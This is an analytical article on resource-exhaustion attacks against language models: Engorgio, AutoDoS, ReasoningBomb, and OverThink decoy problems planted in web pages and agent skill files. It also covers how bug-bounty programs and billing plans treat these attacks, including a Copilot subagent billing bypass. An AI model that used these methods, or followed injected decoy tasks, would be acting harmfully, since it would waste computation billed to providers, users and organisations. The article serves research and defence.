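Other early methods changed a few characters or words in an ordinary sentence. Modern tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, break an unfamiliar string into smaller known pieces instead of replacing it with a generic "unknown" token. This has made models more tolerant of typos, which Dong and colleagues say makes these methods largely ineffective.

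Shumailov and colleagues wrote about providers that charged by the query and so absorbed the cost of a word split into too many tokens, whereas a provider that charges by the token passes that cost on to the sender.

### Delaying the stop token

Attackers can still make the output longer by making the end-of-sequence token less likely. Suppose, as a simplification, that this token has the same probability *p* at every step. Then:

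average length ≈ 1 / *p*

chance of passing *n* tokens without stopping = (1 − *p*)^*n*

Runaway generation is output that continues far past a useful answer because the model does not stop. In a simplified case, the model has the same probability *p* of stopping at each token. If *p* is 1 in 500, answers average about 500 tokens, and only about two in a billion pass 10,000. If a prompt lowers *p* to 1 in 50,000, about 82% of answers pass 10,000. In reality the probability changes with every token and rises wherever an answer could naturally end, so an attacker has to keep it low at all of those points.

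Engorgio, an attack by Dong and colleagues, directly lowers the stop token's probability at every position in the text, because nobody can predict exactly where an answer would have ended. The attacker must be able to inspect the model's internals. The method also favours text to which the model assigns high probability, which makes the long continuation more likely to follow from the prompt.

The team tested 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. On the six base models, which only continue a text, Engorgio prompts filled roughly 90% or more of the allowed length, compared with at most 40% for ordinary prompts. On the seven models further trained on instructions or conversations, Engorgio prompts produced outputs up to 13 times as long as those from comparison methods.

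*Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoDoS, an attack that does not need access to the model's internals. AutoDoS requests a long answer by using a helper model to expand a simple question into many separate sub-questions, and refines the wording around them through repeated trials. The prompt also disguises the length of the requested answer, because some models otherwise cut their answers short. In one comparison, outputs on all three models reached the maximum length, which was 16,384 tokens for GPT-4o mini and 8,192 for two smaller models.

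Zhang and colleagues' headline slowdown of more than 250 times comes from Ministral, one of four models in the timing test. Responses took about 105 times as long on Qwen, 104 times on Llama and 20 times on Gemma.

It is hard to call the AutoDoS result a malfunction. The model writes at length because the prompt contains many questions, and a customer who really had those questions would want them all answered. The rambling that follows an Engorgio prompt is more plausibly a flaw, because the prompt is a string of nonsense.

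### The over-generation benchmark

The Engorgio and AutoDoS papers used different models, length limits and comparison prompts, so their results are little help in judging which attack is stronger. In December 2025, Manu and colleagues published a benchmark that holds all attackers to the same rules. An attacker may send text, read the output and know how the model splits text into tokens, but may not see the model's internals.

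The main measure is the over-generation factor (OGF):

OGF = generated tokens / context window

Most of the models have a context window of 4,096 tokens, and the benchmark lets them write up to 16,384, so an answer that reaches the limit scores 4. The benchmark also records running time and counts stalls, which are runs that reach the limit without producing an end-of-sequence token.

The first of its two attackers, EOGen, is an evolutionary search similar to the one for sponge examples. Its prompts are three to seven tokens long and drawn from English words. The search rewards long answers and penalises early stops and longer prompts, and a full search takes about 10,000 queries. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, EOGen's prompts reached an average OGF of 1.39, and 25.2% of runs produced output at least twice as long as the context window. By comparison, ordinary instructions averaged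 0.27, random words 0.51, and explicit requests never to stop 0.96.

EOGen found much less on the other two models. It averaged 0.47 on Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.42 for random words, and 0.49 on DeepSeek-Coder 7B, compared with 0.50 for random words. Manu and colleagues write that EOGen beats every baseline across the models, but these averages don't support that.

Placing the same prompts at the end of an ordinary instruction lowered the average to 0.74 on Phi-3-mini but raised it to 0.58 on Llama 2 and 0.59 on DeepSeek-Coder. All three are still about two and a half times the averages for instructions alone. The benchmark did not include random words in that position, so some of that increase might come from adding any words to the end of a request.

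The second attacker, RL-GOAL, is a small neural network that writes prefixes of up to 64 tokens. The team trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The reward rose as the victim's answer approached a target length, and the targets grew during training. The team trained RL-GOAL only against Llama 2 7B, then ran it 1,000 times against each of four models.

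| Model | Average OGF without and with the prefix | Runs of at least twice the window | Stalls | Average time without and with the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66, 2.70 | 64.3% | 46.0% | 48.7 s, 220.2 s |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.36, 2.04 | 36.0% | 28.7% | 39.8 s, 288.9 s |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.82, 1.52 | 13.6% | 0.3% | 49.3 s, 82.5 s |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.09, 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.0 s, 52.5 s |

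RL-GOAL transferred well to Phi-3-mini, which was not used to train the attack, but it almost never made Llama 2 13B Chat produce output twice as long as its context window. Phi-3-mini was the easiest target even though it is also instruction-tuned, so chat training alone doesn't explain Llama 2's resistance.

Manu and colleagues also replaced the trained attacker with one that picked tokens at random, which still raised the average OGF on Llama 2 7B from 0.36 to 0.91. Random text therefore accounts for about a third of the attack's effect. Training added the extreme cases. With the trained attacker, 36.0% of runs reached twice the window, compared with only 3.4% of runs with random prefixes.

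None of the victim models has more than 13 billion parameters, and the team warns that it did not test large models or context windows of 32,000 tokens or more. The OGF is also poorly suited to current hosted services. GPT-6 Astra's output limit is only about an eighth of its context window, so its OGF could never exceed about 0.12, even if the model never stopped on its own.

### A second place for cost to grow

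In a reasoning model, generation can run long in two places: the reasoning and the visible answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the provider's cost for a request as:

cost ≈ *κ* × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

Here *κ* is the average compute needed to process one token. The formula leaves out the extra compute that later tokens need, so it probably understates the compute used by very long reasoning.

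Reasoning helps an attacker because a difficult question can make a model generate thousands of tokens to reach a one-line answer. The prompt doesn't have to contain gibberish or ask for a long text. Across the ten models that Liu and colleagues tested, problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, produced 11,926 tokens on average, compared with 1,158 for short factual questions. A student who asks for help with competition mathematics therefore costs the provider about ten times as much as someone checking a fact.

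Older attacks do little to lengthen a model's reasoning. AutoDoS produced an average of 11,585 tokens in the same tests, but only about 1,200 reasoning tokens on the reasoning models.

Two attacks from 2025 target the reasoning itself. The excessive reasoning attack, by Si and colleagues, adds an optimised ending to a prompt to prolong the reasoning. According to Liu and colleagues, this ending reads as gibberish, so a simple filter can catch it. POT, by Li and colleagues, keeps its prompts in natural language and does not need access to the model's internals. However, it is slow because it waits for the target's full response before judging each attempt, as does ThinkTrap, another attack on services whose internals are hidden.

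This kind of search slows down as it finds stronger prompts, because each one takes longer to test. In a timing test with seven prompts of increasing strength, the response to the weakest took 23 seconds and the response to the strongest took 191. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes the same problem in genetic searches for sponge inputs, which can take prohibitively long when the attacker can see only the target's responses.

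### How ReasoningBomb works

Liu and colleagues predict how long a model will reason instead of waiting for it to finish. They ran about 1,000 puzzles through an open reasoning model and recorded the length of its reasoning on each. They then trained a small predictor to estimate that length from the model's internal state just after it had read the puzzle. Each estimate takes the same short time, however long the full response would have been.

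The predictor correctly identified which of two unfamiliar puzzles led to longer reasoning about 71% of the time, and it did equally well on a model it had not been built for. That was accurate enough to guide training, since the method mainly needs to rank prompts against each other.

The attacker is also a language model, Qwen3-8B. The team first fine-tuned it on short puzzles, making separate versions with limits of 128, 256 and 512 tokens. They then used reinforcement learning to reward puzzles predicted to cause long reasoning. A penalty for drifting from the original model's writing style kept the puzzles in natural language. The reward also encouraged variety. Without this, the attacker wrote nearly the same puzzle every time, and a provider could save some work by recognising the repetition.

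The team tested two models without a separate reasoning stage (DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2), five open reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2, Nemotron 3 Nano and two versions of Qwen3) and three commercial ones (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro). They generated 150 puzzles with each version of the attacker and sent each puzzle three times. To limit the burden on commercial services, they sent those models only a tenth of the puzzles, so the commercial results come from about 15 prompts per attacker version.

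The 256-token version produced the longest responses, averaging 18,759 tokens. It produced 4,148 tokens on DeepSeek-V3 and 21,538 on DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering. The extra tokens were not always reasoning, which made up 98% of GPT-5's output by the provider's own count, but only 28% of Claude's.

Most of this effect occurs without the training. When the team asked the original Qwen3-8B for difficult puzzles, without letting it reason first, the victim models wrote 13,904 tokens on average. Training raised that by 35%.

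Other attacks outperformed ReasoningBomb on some models. On Claude, AutoDoS produced 32,285 tokens, more than any version of ReasoningBomb. On GPT-5, OverThink, which plants decoy problems in material the model reads, produced 11,301 tokens, compared with 9,746 for the best ReasoningBomb version.

### Amplification

Liu and colleagues put more weight on amplification, which they define as:

amplification = (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) / input tokens

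The 128-token version used about 60 input tokens on average and produced 17,096 output tokens, or about 285 output tokens per input token. The paper reports a ratio of 286.7 from unrounded figures, and 302 when it averages the ten models' individual ratios.

| Prompts | Average input tokens | Average output tokens | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 32 | 1,158 | 36 |
| AIME 2024 problems | 123 | 11,926 | 97 |
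| Engorgio, 128-token version | 30 | 731 | 24 |
| AutoDoS | 5,215 | 11,585 | 2.2 |
| Puzzles from the untrained Qwen3-8B | 270 | 13,904 | 51 |
| ReasoningBomb, 128-token version | 60 | 17,096 | 287 |
| ReasoningBomb, 256-token version | 180 | 18,759 | 104 |
| ReasoningBomb, 512-token version | 375 | 17,570 | 47 |

Engorgio's poor result here says little about its original setting, because it needs the target's internals and these tests did not provide them.

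Amplification, the ratio of reply size to request size, is a measure taken from network attacks in which an attacker sends small requests to a third party's server and has much larger replies delivered to the victim. The attacker's bandwidth limits such an attack, so the ratio matters a great deal. It matters less for prompts, because even the AutoDoS prompts are only about 20 kilobytes of text, which anyone can send in an instant. A short factual question has 16 times the amplification of an AutoDoS prompt but produces a tenth of the output.

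The amplification ratio can be very misleading about cost. The 128-token version of ReasoningBomb has 129 times the amplification of AutoDoS, but its average exchange would cost only 35% more at GPT-6.2 Astra's standard rates, about $0.68 compared with about $0.51.

If two prompts both reach a fixed output cap, the longer one costs the provider slightly more, because its extra input tokens also need processing. This follows from Liu and colleagues' own cost formula, although they argue that the shortest prompt that reliably triggers the longest response is also the most expensive for the provider. For a bounty report, the total number of tokens and their price are better evidence of cost than the ratio of output to input tokens. A high ratio does show that the attacker needed few resources, which Microsoft considers when it decides whether to fix a denial-of-service flaw.

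### Detecting the prompts

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a provider could filter out their ReasoningBomb prompts, using one target model, Qwen3-32B, and the 512-token version of the attack. The first check flagged prompts with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly, such as gibberish. The second used GPT-4o to flag prompts that seemed designed to waste computation, and the third used it to check the first 2,000 tokens of each response for signs of an attack. Together, the checks caught every Engorgio and AutoDoS prompt but only 1.6% of the ReasoningBomb prompts.

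The same checks also flagged 1.6% of the puzzles from the untrained Qwen3-8B, so training did not make the prompts noticeably harder to detect. They flagged 1.1% of the AIME problems too, which means they barely distinguished attacks from legitimate math problems. Stricter filters would probably block more students along with the attackers, whereas a provider can cap output without guessing why someone sent a prompt.

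This also complicates a bounty report, because the prompt breaks no rule of grammar or content and the model is working on a hard puzzle, as its developer intended. A triager could reasonably ask how the finding differs from a difficult homework question.

### From long responses to harm

Nearly all of these studies measure the effect on the attacker's own request. Shumailov's team timed translations on an account it had paid for, and Manu and colleagues ran the victim models on their own hardware. For commercial models, Liu and colleagues used the token counts that the providers reported. None of these measurements shows whether another customer waited longer, lost part of an allowance or paid more. On a service with spare capacity, a response of 20,000 tokens may affect nobody else.

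Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring harm to other users, though only in a simulation. They mixed ReasoningBomb prompts with ordinary users' short factual questions on one server with eight GPUs. With responses capped at about 32,000 tokens, the attacks made up 10% of requests but took 64.3% of the computing time, and the number of ordinary requests completed per minute fell from 8.52 to 4.28. With a cap of about 4,000 tokens, the attacks took 27.4% of the computing time, and ordinary requests completed per minute fell from 9.65 to 6.90.

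The simulated server handled requests one at a time, in order, using all eight GPUs for each, so one long response delayed every request behind it. Commercial servers process many requests at once, so a long response would usually take up part of a machine's capacity instead of blocking it, and a large provider can spread the load over many machines. Making attack traffic a tenth of all requests is also easy on a single test server, but it would take an enormous number of requests on a service with millions of users. An attack on that scale starts to look like the floods that bounty programs exclude.

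## Costs that fall on the attacker's own account

A researcher who sends a runaway prompt from an ordinary account can easily prove that it works, because the account's usage record shows the tokens. But the record shows no victim, and under most programs' rules that is enough to close the report. In notes on its severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft (2023) usually marks a scenario "Not in scope" when it harms only the attacker, as with a manipulated response that nobody else sees. The same notes classify flaws that make a model respond slowly as denial of service. Microsoft therefore regards a slow model as a security matter, but presumably not when the slowdown affects only the attacker.

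### The argument for exclusion

No company sets out the whole argument. Reconstructed from several companies' rules, it goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker has permission to use the account.
2. The attacker receives the computation that the account pays for.
3. The requests cross no boundary between users.
4. The attacker gains nothing that ordinary heavy use would not give.
5. So the prompt is an expensive way to use the service, and there is no vulnerability to reward.

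GitHub reasons this way about Actions, its service for running automated jobs such as software tests. It calls deliberate misuse of the service's processor, memory or network limits a known issue and doesn't pay for reports of it. A dedicated team tracks abusive users, so GitHub leaves the problem to that team rather than to the people who fix software.

Permission to use an account does not obviously include permission to waste computation on purpose, and a provider could forbid that in its terms. But a user can break those terms without exploiting a software flaw. If the attacker stole the account or opened it with a stolen card, the use is unauthorized and somebody else pays. Even then, the flaw to report is whatever made the theft or fraud possible, and the wasted computation only increases the loss.

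The claim about boundaries holds for data, since a long answer on one account exposes nothing from another. It is less certain for shared hardware, but a researcher who has measured only their own response has no evidence about other users' responses.

The claim that the attacker gains nothing extra is harder to pin down. An attacker who wants to hurt the provider gains from the waste itself, which ordinary customers don't want. But a triager can judge what the software allowed much more easily than what the sender intended. Judged by what the software allowed, the claim means that the attacker got nothing from the server that a heavy user couldn't have got. This is true of the many-question AutoDoS prompts, but not of any prompt that yields more computation than the account allows.

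That leaves the claim that the attacker receives what the account pays for. Whether it is true depends on the billing plan.

### One response under three plans

Suppose the 75-token prompt from the earlier example now produces a 32,000-token response. That is about the length AutoDoS reached on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a quarter of the maximum output OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra, so the length alone does not look abnormal.

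A customer of the programming interface pays $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, as in the earlier example, so the response costs:

32,000 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $1.28

The prompt adds less than a tenth of a cent to the cost of each request. An attacker who repeats the request a thousand times pays $1,280 for useless text, and the provider presumably makes a profit. OpenAI also charges more for long contexts, raising GPT-6 Astra's output rate from $50 to $75 per million tokens, which covers some of the extra work that long requests take. When attackers pay for their own usage this way, the argument for excluding these attacks from bug bounty programs is very strong.

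According to Yotta Labs (2026), ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise subscriptions included GPT-6 Astra at no extra charge in October, with a weekly or monthly cap on messages. If GPT-6.2 Astra comes on the same terms, the 32,000-token response adds nothing to the subscriber's bill and uses one message, just as a one-line answer would, so the provider bears the whole extra cost.

A hypothetical plan costs $100 a month and allows 200 messages. If each exchange costs about five cents at API prices, like the ordinary request in the earlier example, a subscriber who uses the full allowance receives about $10 worth of computation. If every answer runs to 32,000 tokens, the same allowance is worth $256. API prices include a margin, so the provider's real cost is lower, but the provider still loses money in the second case if serving the tokens costs more than 39% of the list price.

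A sender on a free tier pays nothing. The provider would probably use a cheaper model there, which limits the damage. OpenAI charges API customers $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, its two smaller GPT-6 models.

| Plan and model | Sender's extra payment | What else the sender uses up | Value at API prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per token, GPT-6.2 Astra | $1.28 | Nothing | $1.28 |
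| Subscription with a message cap, GPT-6.2 Astra | $0 | One message | $1.28 |
| Free tier, if it runs GPT-6 Sol | $0 | Part of the free allowance | $0.32 |
| Free tier, if it runs GPT-6 Luna | $0 | Part of the free allowance | $0.016 |

The cost of a response depends heavily on the model. eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing* (2026) lists gpt-5.6-cyber, a specialist model, at $75 per million output tokens. At that price, the same response costs $2.40, 150 times as much as on Luna. A token count is therefore little use for estimating cost unless the report also names the model.

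So the second premise is false for two of the three plans, at least if "pays for" means paying the cost of the particular response. A defender of exclusion can answer that a subscriber pays for an allowance, not individual responses. On this view, the attacker receives what the plan promised, and the provider's loss comes from the price it chose.

### Pricing, bans and many accounts

That answer has considerable merit. With a message cap and a maximum output length, a provider can calculate the most one subscriber could cost before it sells the plan. Most subscribers will cost far less, and their fees cover the few who come close to the maximum. If one account persistently costs too much, the provider can slow it down or close it.

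A provider can also change how it charges. GitHub (2025) gave each paying user of Copilot, its coding assistant, a monthly allowance of "premium requests" for the more expensive models. The allowance counted requests regardless of their length. One Copilot user described agents working for days on a single prompt that cost 12 cents. The plan allowed such use, even though it fitted the provider's costs badly. In June 2026 GitHub replaced the count with monthly credits that customers use up by the token. OpenAI made a similar change for business customers on token-based agreements, charging them by token instead of by model and number of messages. It tells them that higher reasoning effort can use more tokens at the same price per token, so they pay for long reasoning.

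These changes strengthen the case for exclusion because they move the cost back to the account that caused it. They also make accidents more expensive for customers. Visual Studio Magazine's *Slammed by Copilot Usage-Based Billing on Day 1* (2026) is a journalist's account of a Copilot session that went wrong on the first day of the new plan and nearly exhausted the month's credits. The headline gives an expected June bill of $180. The account received the computation it was charged for, but the journalist had not wanted it. Since no attacker was involved, this is a matter for customer support, but it shows that a per-token bill is weak evidence of value received.

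The harder objection is that one person can control many accounts. If a free tier allowed ten 32,000-token responses a day, one account would cost the provider at most 16 cents a day at Luna's API price. Ten thousand accounts would cost up to $1,600 a day, or $32,000 if the free model were Sol. No account would exceed its quota or do anything that a heavy user wouldn't do, so every step of the argument would hold for each one. Bans also help less here, because the attacker loses only a free account and can open another.

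This shows that a provider can suffer a real loss without any account exceeding its limit. But the long prompt matters little, because the same person could use as much compute with a larger number of short questions. The weakness is whatever let one person open and run ten thousand accounts. A report that demonstrates a long answer on one account and then multiplies by ten thousand assumes that one person can run that many accounts, which is what it needs to prove. GitHub treats reports of missing rate limits much as it treats reports of traffic floods, and would probably treat this one the same way.

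Google's older abuse rules suggest what a better report would contain. Google accepts a technique for posting enough fake reviews on Google Maps to shift a business's rating without detection by its abuse systems, but not a report that a particular business probably has fake ratings. By the same reasoning, a method of running thousands of AI accounts undetected would qualify, but a single wasteful account would not. Google also warns that abuse reports can take longer to assess, because reviewers study its existing defences and the incentives of likely abusers. Attackers have less incentive to waste computation than to obtain it for free. A vandal or a rival might enjoy a provider's loss but would make no money from it, whereas someone who obtains unlimited free computation can use it or sell it.

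OpenAI addresses the many-accounts problem more directly in its Safety Bug Bounty. The program accepts reports of ways to bypass anti-automation controls, manipulate account trust signals, or evade restrictions, suspensions and bans. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* also lists findings that break rate limits and bugs that enable mass account creation. Excluding attackers depends on working limits and bans, and OpenAI offers to pay people who find ways around them.

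The rewards are moderate. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500 for high-severity issues that researchers can reproduce consistently and submit with clear recommendations. Quinn reports the same maximum and attributes the $100,000 figure to OpenAI's separate security program, so the higher amount in Gend's blog post probably belongs to that program too. In the safety program's first few days, two reports earned an average of $500.

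### Using a quota and getting around it

Heavy use within a quota can cost the provider the same amount as bypassing the quota. One way to tell them apart is to check the provider's records afterwards. The attacker has only used the quota if the account shows all the usage and the server will refuse further requests once the allowance runs out. If the system failed to count some of the usage, or kept serving the account after its allowance ran out, the attacker has bypassed the quota.

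The difference matters because the fourth premise no longer holds. A customer who gets around a quota receives computation that no amount of ordinary use would have provided. The flaw is also in a specific place, usually a missing check on what the account's plan allows, which security engineers call an entitlement flaw. A developer can fix the flaw without shortening anyone's legitimate answers.

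Google's AI program has a relevant category, which SecurityWeek describes as attacks that "enable server-side features without authorization". heise online's *Google*, a report on the program's launch, calls it unauthorized product use and notes that it pays less than the serious flaws. A free account that reaches a model reserved for paying customers fits the category well. A 32,000-token answer within the daily allowance does not fit, because the account was entitled to every feature it used. A reviewer could decide either way about an account that keeps using a permitted model after its allowance runs out, since Google authorised the feature but not the quantity. In that case, the researcher would do better to report the server's failure to enforce the allowance than the amount of text it produced.

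A flaw that lets a free account use a paid model belongs in OpenAI's security program, not its safety program. The same is arguably true of a flaw that lets an account exceed its allowance. OpenAI recognised such flaws early on. GBHackers reported that the original bounty scope included "payment based bugs" and queries to private models.

Bypassing a limit does not always earn a bounty, though. GitHub excludes resource use in a user's own workspace, including tricks for bypassing disk partition limits. It also treats the option to turn off certain features, such as a project's wiki, as more of a convenience than a hard security boundary, and does not pay for reports of reaching those features another way. It does pay for reports of access to functions that an account's privileges should not allow. A report about bypassing a quota therefore has to show that the company relies on the limit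 to decide what an account may have.

Copilot is the clearest public test of these ideas. Before GitHub moved to token-based credits, someone found that Copilot in the code editor VS Code could pass work to a subagent, a second AI agent that the first one starts for part of a job. Gallagher explains in *How VS Code Copilot Chat Premium Features Leak into Subagents* that the subagent could use a premium model while the user was billed at the rate for a cheaper or free one. The public bug report describes the result as unlimited free premium requests. The reporter wrote that they had first sent it to Microsoft's Security Response Center, which said billing bypasses were outside its scope and told them several times to file it publicly.

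The argument for exclusion does not apply to this case. The user had permission to run Copilot and harmed no other customer, but the billing record was wrong and the user gained computation that the plan did not include. Gallagher calls this a vulnerability or a billing logic bug, depending on one's perspective. Microsoft's decision makes more sense given the purpose of its bounties. In the rules for its consumer Copilot program, Microsoft says it wants flaws with a "direct and demonstrable impact on the security of our customers", and lost revenue does not endanger customers.

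Classifying the bug as an access-control flaw would not have settled the matter either. GitHub sends reports about Copilot Chat in VS Code to Microsoft's bounty program. Microsoft's consumer Copilot program pays $3,000 to $20,000 for complete reports of improper access control, but its product list does not include GitHub's assistant. Neither program covered the reporter's finding, and anyone who read the public issue could then learn how to get the premium model for free, which is a poor outcome for a company that cares about its revenue, however it classifies the bug.

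### Few decisions are public

The Copilot case became public only because Microsoft told the reporter to file it publicly. Other public triage decisions about compute costs that fall on the attacker's own account are very rare. HackerOne's *Is Public Disclosure Right For You?* explains that security teams can prevent the disclosure of any report on the platform, so a rejected report usually leaves no public record. The lack of published rejections and rewards therefore doesn't show that researchers never send such reports or that companies never pay for them.

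Researchers' own accounts are also incomplete. Sapariya (2025), in *Anatomy of a "Denial of Wallet" Attack on a Modern LLM Endpoint*, describes a financial analytics website where users could ask a model to summarise their figures. The site rejected long passages of text and ignored instructions hidden in the data. It accepted both six and 50 rows of valid numbers, but took noticeably longer to process the 50 and returned a longer summary. Sapariya concluded that the number of rows had no limit and that an attacker could send a thousand. Sapariya also argued that the flaw deserved a high severity rating because a user with few privileges could cost the company thousands of dollars. The write-up doesn't include a bill, a triage decision or a reward.

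That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A business could reasonably have fifty expenses, and the test did not rule out a limit of 100 rows. Each row in the example is about 45 characters, or roughly 11 tokens. Even at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, a thousand rows would add about nine cents of input, and an attacker would need more than 11,000 such requests to add $1,000. The severity depends on whether the site would have allowed that many, which Sapariya didn't test. The report does have one advantage over a report of a long answer in the researcher's own chat. If the website pays the model provider and charges its users a flat fee, the company pays for the attacker's requests.

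### An allowance shared by a whole organisation

The same separation can occur inside a single customer. Under GitHub's 2025 rules, each user on a Business or Enterprise plan had a personal monthly allowance, so an employee who wasted it mostly harmed themselves. If 500 employees instead share one pool, one of them can run a script that empties it by the second day, leaving the other 499 to wait for the next month or for an administrator to buy more.

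The employee had permission to use the service, and if the employer counts as the account holder, it received what it paid for. Microsoft classifies a flaw as cross-tenant when an attacker in one tenant, meaning one customer organisation, can reach the data or resources of any other. This attack isn't cross-tenant because the employee never leaves their own tenant, but it is clearly cross-user, since 499 other people lose the service. Google asks for an effect on another account, and a colleague's account would satisfy that wording. There seems to be no public ruling on this point.

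The best reason to exclude the case is that an employer has remedies a stranger lacks. It knows who the employee is, can discipline them, and may be able to set a limit for each person. If the product offers such a limit and the administrator left it off, the vendor can fairly call this a configuration problem, and Microsoft's Copilot rules exclude vulnerabilities based on user configuration. If the product has no such limit, the employer could not have prevented the loss, and the report starts to resemble Google's contact-lookup example, where a missing quota turns an ordinary feature into an abuse risk. A vendor might still file it as a feature request.

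The harm also depends on how quickly one employee can drain the pool. A pool worth $10,000 at API prices covers about 7,800 of the 32,000-token responses. If each takes five minutes, an employee who sends the requests one after another needs 27 days to drain it, so a monthly allowance might run out no sooner than it otherwise would. An employee who runs 30 at once drains it in under a day. A researcher who wants the vendor to take the case seriously should therefore show how many requests one person can run in parallel. They can do this with a small test pool, without depriving any colleagues.

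If the employer did set a personal limit and the employee found a way past it, the argument for exclusion is very weak. The employee has taken computation that the administrator had refused, and the vendor's customer bears the loss. The obstacle in the Copilot billing case was that the loss fell on the vendor's own revenue, which doesn't apply here.

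## Costs placed on another person's account or website

An attacker can use indirect prompt injection to run up costs on another person's AI account without having an account of their own. Search assistants open web pages, email assistants read incoming mail, and coding agents read files from projects they download. Any of this material can contain a hidden task, which the model performs at the user's expense, while the attacker pays only to publish the text.

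When hidden text on a web page makes a model do extra work, who pays for that work depends on the billing plan of the reader who asked about the page, just as it depends on the attacker's plan for requests from the attacker's own account. If the reader's subscription counts messages, the question uses one message as usual, and the vendor bears the extra cost. The hidden text drains the reader's quota unusually fast only if the quota counts tokens or computing time.

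### Decoy problems in a web page

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) adds a decoy problem to text that a victim's system retrieves. The model solves the decoy in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question, so the user sees a normal reply. The attacker must be able to edit a source that the system reads and to send test queries to the target model or a similar one. The attacker does not change the user's question and needs no access to the model's internals.

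Problems that are hard for people don't always make good decoys. A Sudoku puzzle took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens across three models, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest when a task has many small steps they can check, since each failed check makes them try again. In most of their tests, the decoy was a Markov decision process problem, a textbook exercise in calculating the long-run value of a series of states and rewards.

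The team strengthened decoys by having a language model write variants of the best ones so far, measuring how many reasoning tokens each variant caused, and repeating the process. Each decoy also had to give the target model a plausible reason to solve it. When the reason was weak, one model wrote that the task seemed inappropriate and answered the user's question without solving the decoy.

The largest test skipped the strengthening step and used a general decoy that fits into any page. It covered nine models and three sets of questions: 100 FreshQA questions with Wikipedia articles, 100 SQuAD questions with short passages, and 150 MuSR questions that require several steps of deduction from a long story. The table gives results for five of the models, without and with the decoy.

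| Model | Reasoning tokens, FreshQA | Reasoning tokens, SQuAD | Reasoning tokens, MuSR murder mysteries | Accuracy, FreshQA | Accuracy, murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 to 7,150 | 160 to 7,440 | 1,300 to 7,710 | 91% to 95% | 74% to 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 to 3,190 | 220 to 4,450 | 380 to 710 | 89% to 87% | 58% to 52% |
| GPT-5 | 560 to 3,610 | 150 to 2,940 | 1,030 to 5,770 | 84% to 80% | 80% to 74% |
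| Gemini 2.5 | 450 to 5,820 | 160 to 6,120 | 1,180 to 5,680 | 76% to 72% | 58% to 66% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 to 1,710 | 140 to 2,870 | 670 to 1,810 | 78% to 83% | 80% to 66% |

The paper's headline figure, a 46-fold increase in reasoning tokens, is for o1 on SQuAD. It is so large mainly because o1 normally uses only 160 reasoning tokens on those questions. The decoy added 7,280 tokens, which would cost about 29 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price. Kumar and colleagues call the effect a slowdown but measure it in tokens. At 100 tokens per second, the extra reasoning would take about 73 seconds.

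Answers to factual questions mostly stayed correct, and no model's accuracy on FreshQA changed by more than five percentage points. Accuracy on the murder mysteries fell for eight of the nine models, by between 2 and 14 points, which could make an attack easier to notice. Each model was tested on only about 50 mysteries, so a fall of a few points is only a few answers, but a fall for eight of the nine models is unlikely to be chance.

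A stronger decoy, written to fit the subject of the page, raised GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA from 640 tokens to 15,500 without lowering its accuracy. Decoys also worked on models other than the one they were optimised against. One optimised against o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning twelvefold, slightly more than one optimised against DeepSeek-R1 itself. An attacker can therefore prepare the text without querying the victim's system. Newer models were no more resistant. Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

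The team also planted decoys in software projects and gave the projects to three coding agents. The decoys were most effective in a skill file, a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Reasoning tokens rose from 186 to 795 in Codex, from 225 to 622 in Claude Code, and from 722 to 9,175 in OpenCode running the Kimi K2.6 model. The agents' other output also grew, because they sometimes wrote extra programs to solve the decoy. Claude Code's other output rose from 2,495 to 10,545 tokens, a much larger increase than in its reasoning. All the finished software still passed its tests.

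In the question-answering tests, Kumar and colleagues inserted the decoy into text that the model would read anyway. A real attacker must also get the system to choose the page. *CODE* (2026) covers this step with an attack that poisons the collection of documents a system searches. A popular page would reach more victims but cost each one little. If assistants read a poisoned article 10,000 times a day, at 29 cents per read, the total would be about $2,900 a day, possibly spread over so many companies that none would notice.

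### Defences against decoys

Kumar and colleagues tried several defences on MuSR questions, where the general decoy raised the model's reasoning tokens from 540 to 3,710. Three products for detecting malicious prompts (Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard) flagged nothing. The decoy is an ordinary mathematical exercise with no forbidden content.

The team then had GPT-4o filter the retrieved text to keep only what was relevant to the question. This eliminated the extra reasoning caused by the woven-in decoy but cut accuracy from 60% to 30%, because the filter also removed useful information. With the general decoy, reasoning stayed at 3,030 tokens and accuracy fell to zero, presumably because the filter kept the decoy and removed the story.

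Paraphrasing the text worked better, reducing reasoning to 250 tokens for the general decoy and 820 for the woven-in one, with accuracy at 50% and 40%. Kumar and colleagues call the defences largely ineffective, which seems to understate how well paraphrasing worked. The accuracy figures are hard to trust, though, because the same table gives 60% without an attack and 100% under an attack with no defence.

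Cost is a more serious objection to paraphrasing. A FreshQA request carries more than 7,000 input tokens, nearly all of them from Wikipedia. Rewriting that much text would generate about as many tokens as the decoy adds on o1. A much cheaper model could do the rewriting, but it would still add an expense to every request, even though attacks are only occasional.

Lowering the model's reasoning effort also helps somewhat. At o1's low setting, the decoy still multiplied reasoning by 14, but the total was 4,940 tokens, about half the 10,180 at the high setting.

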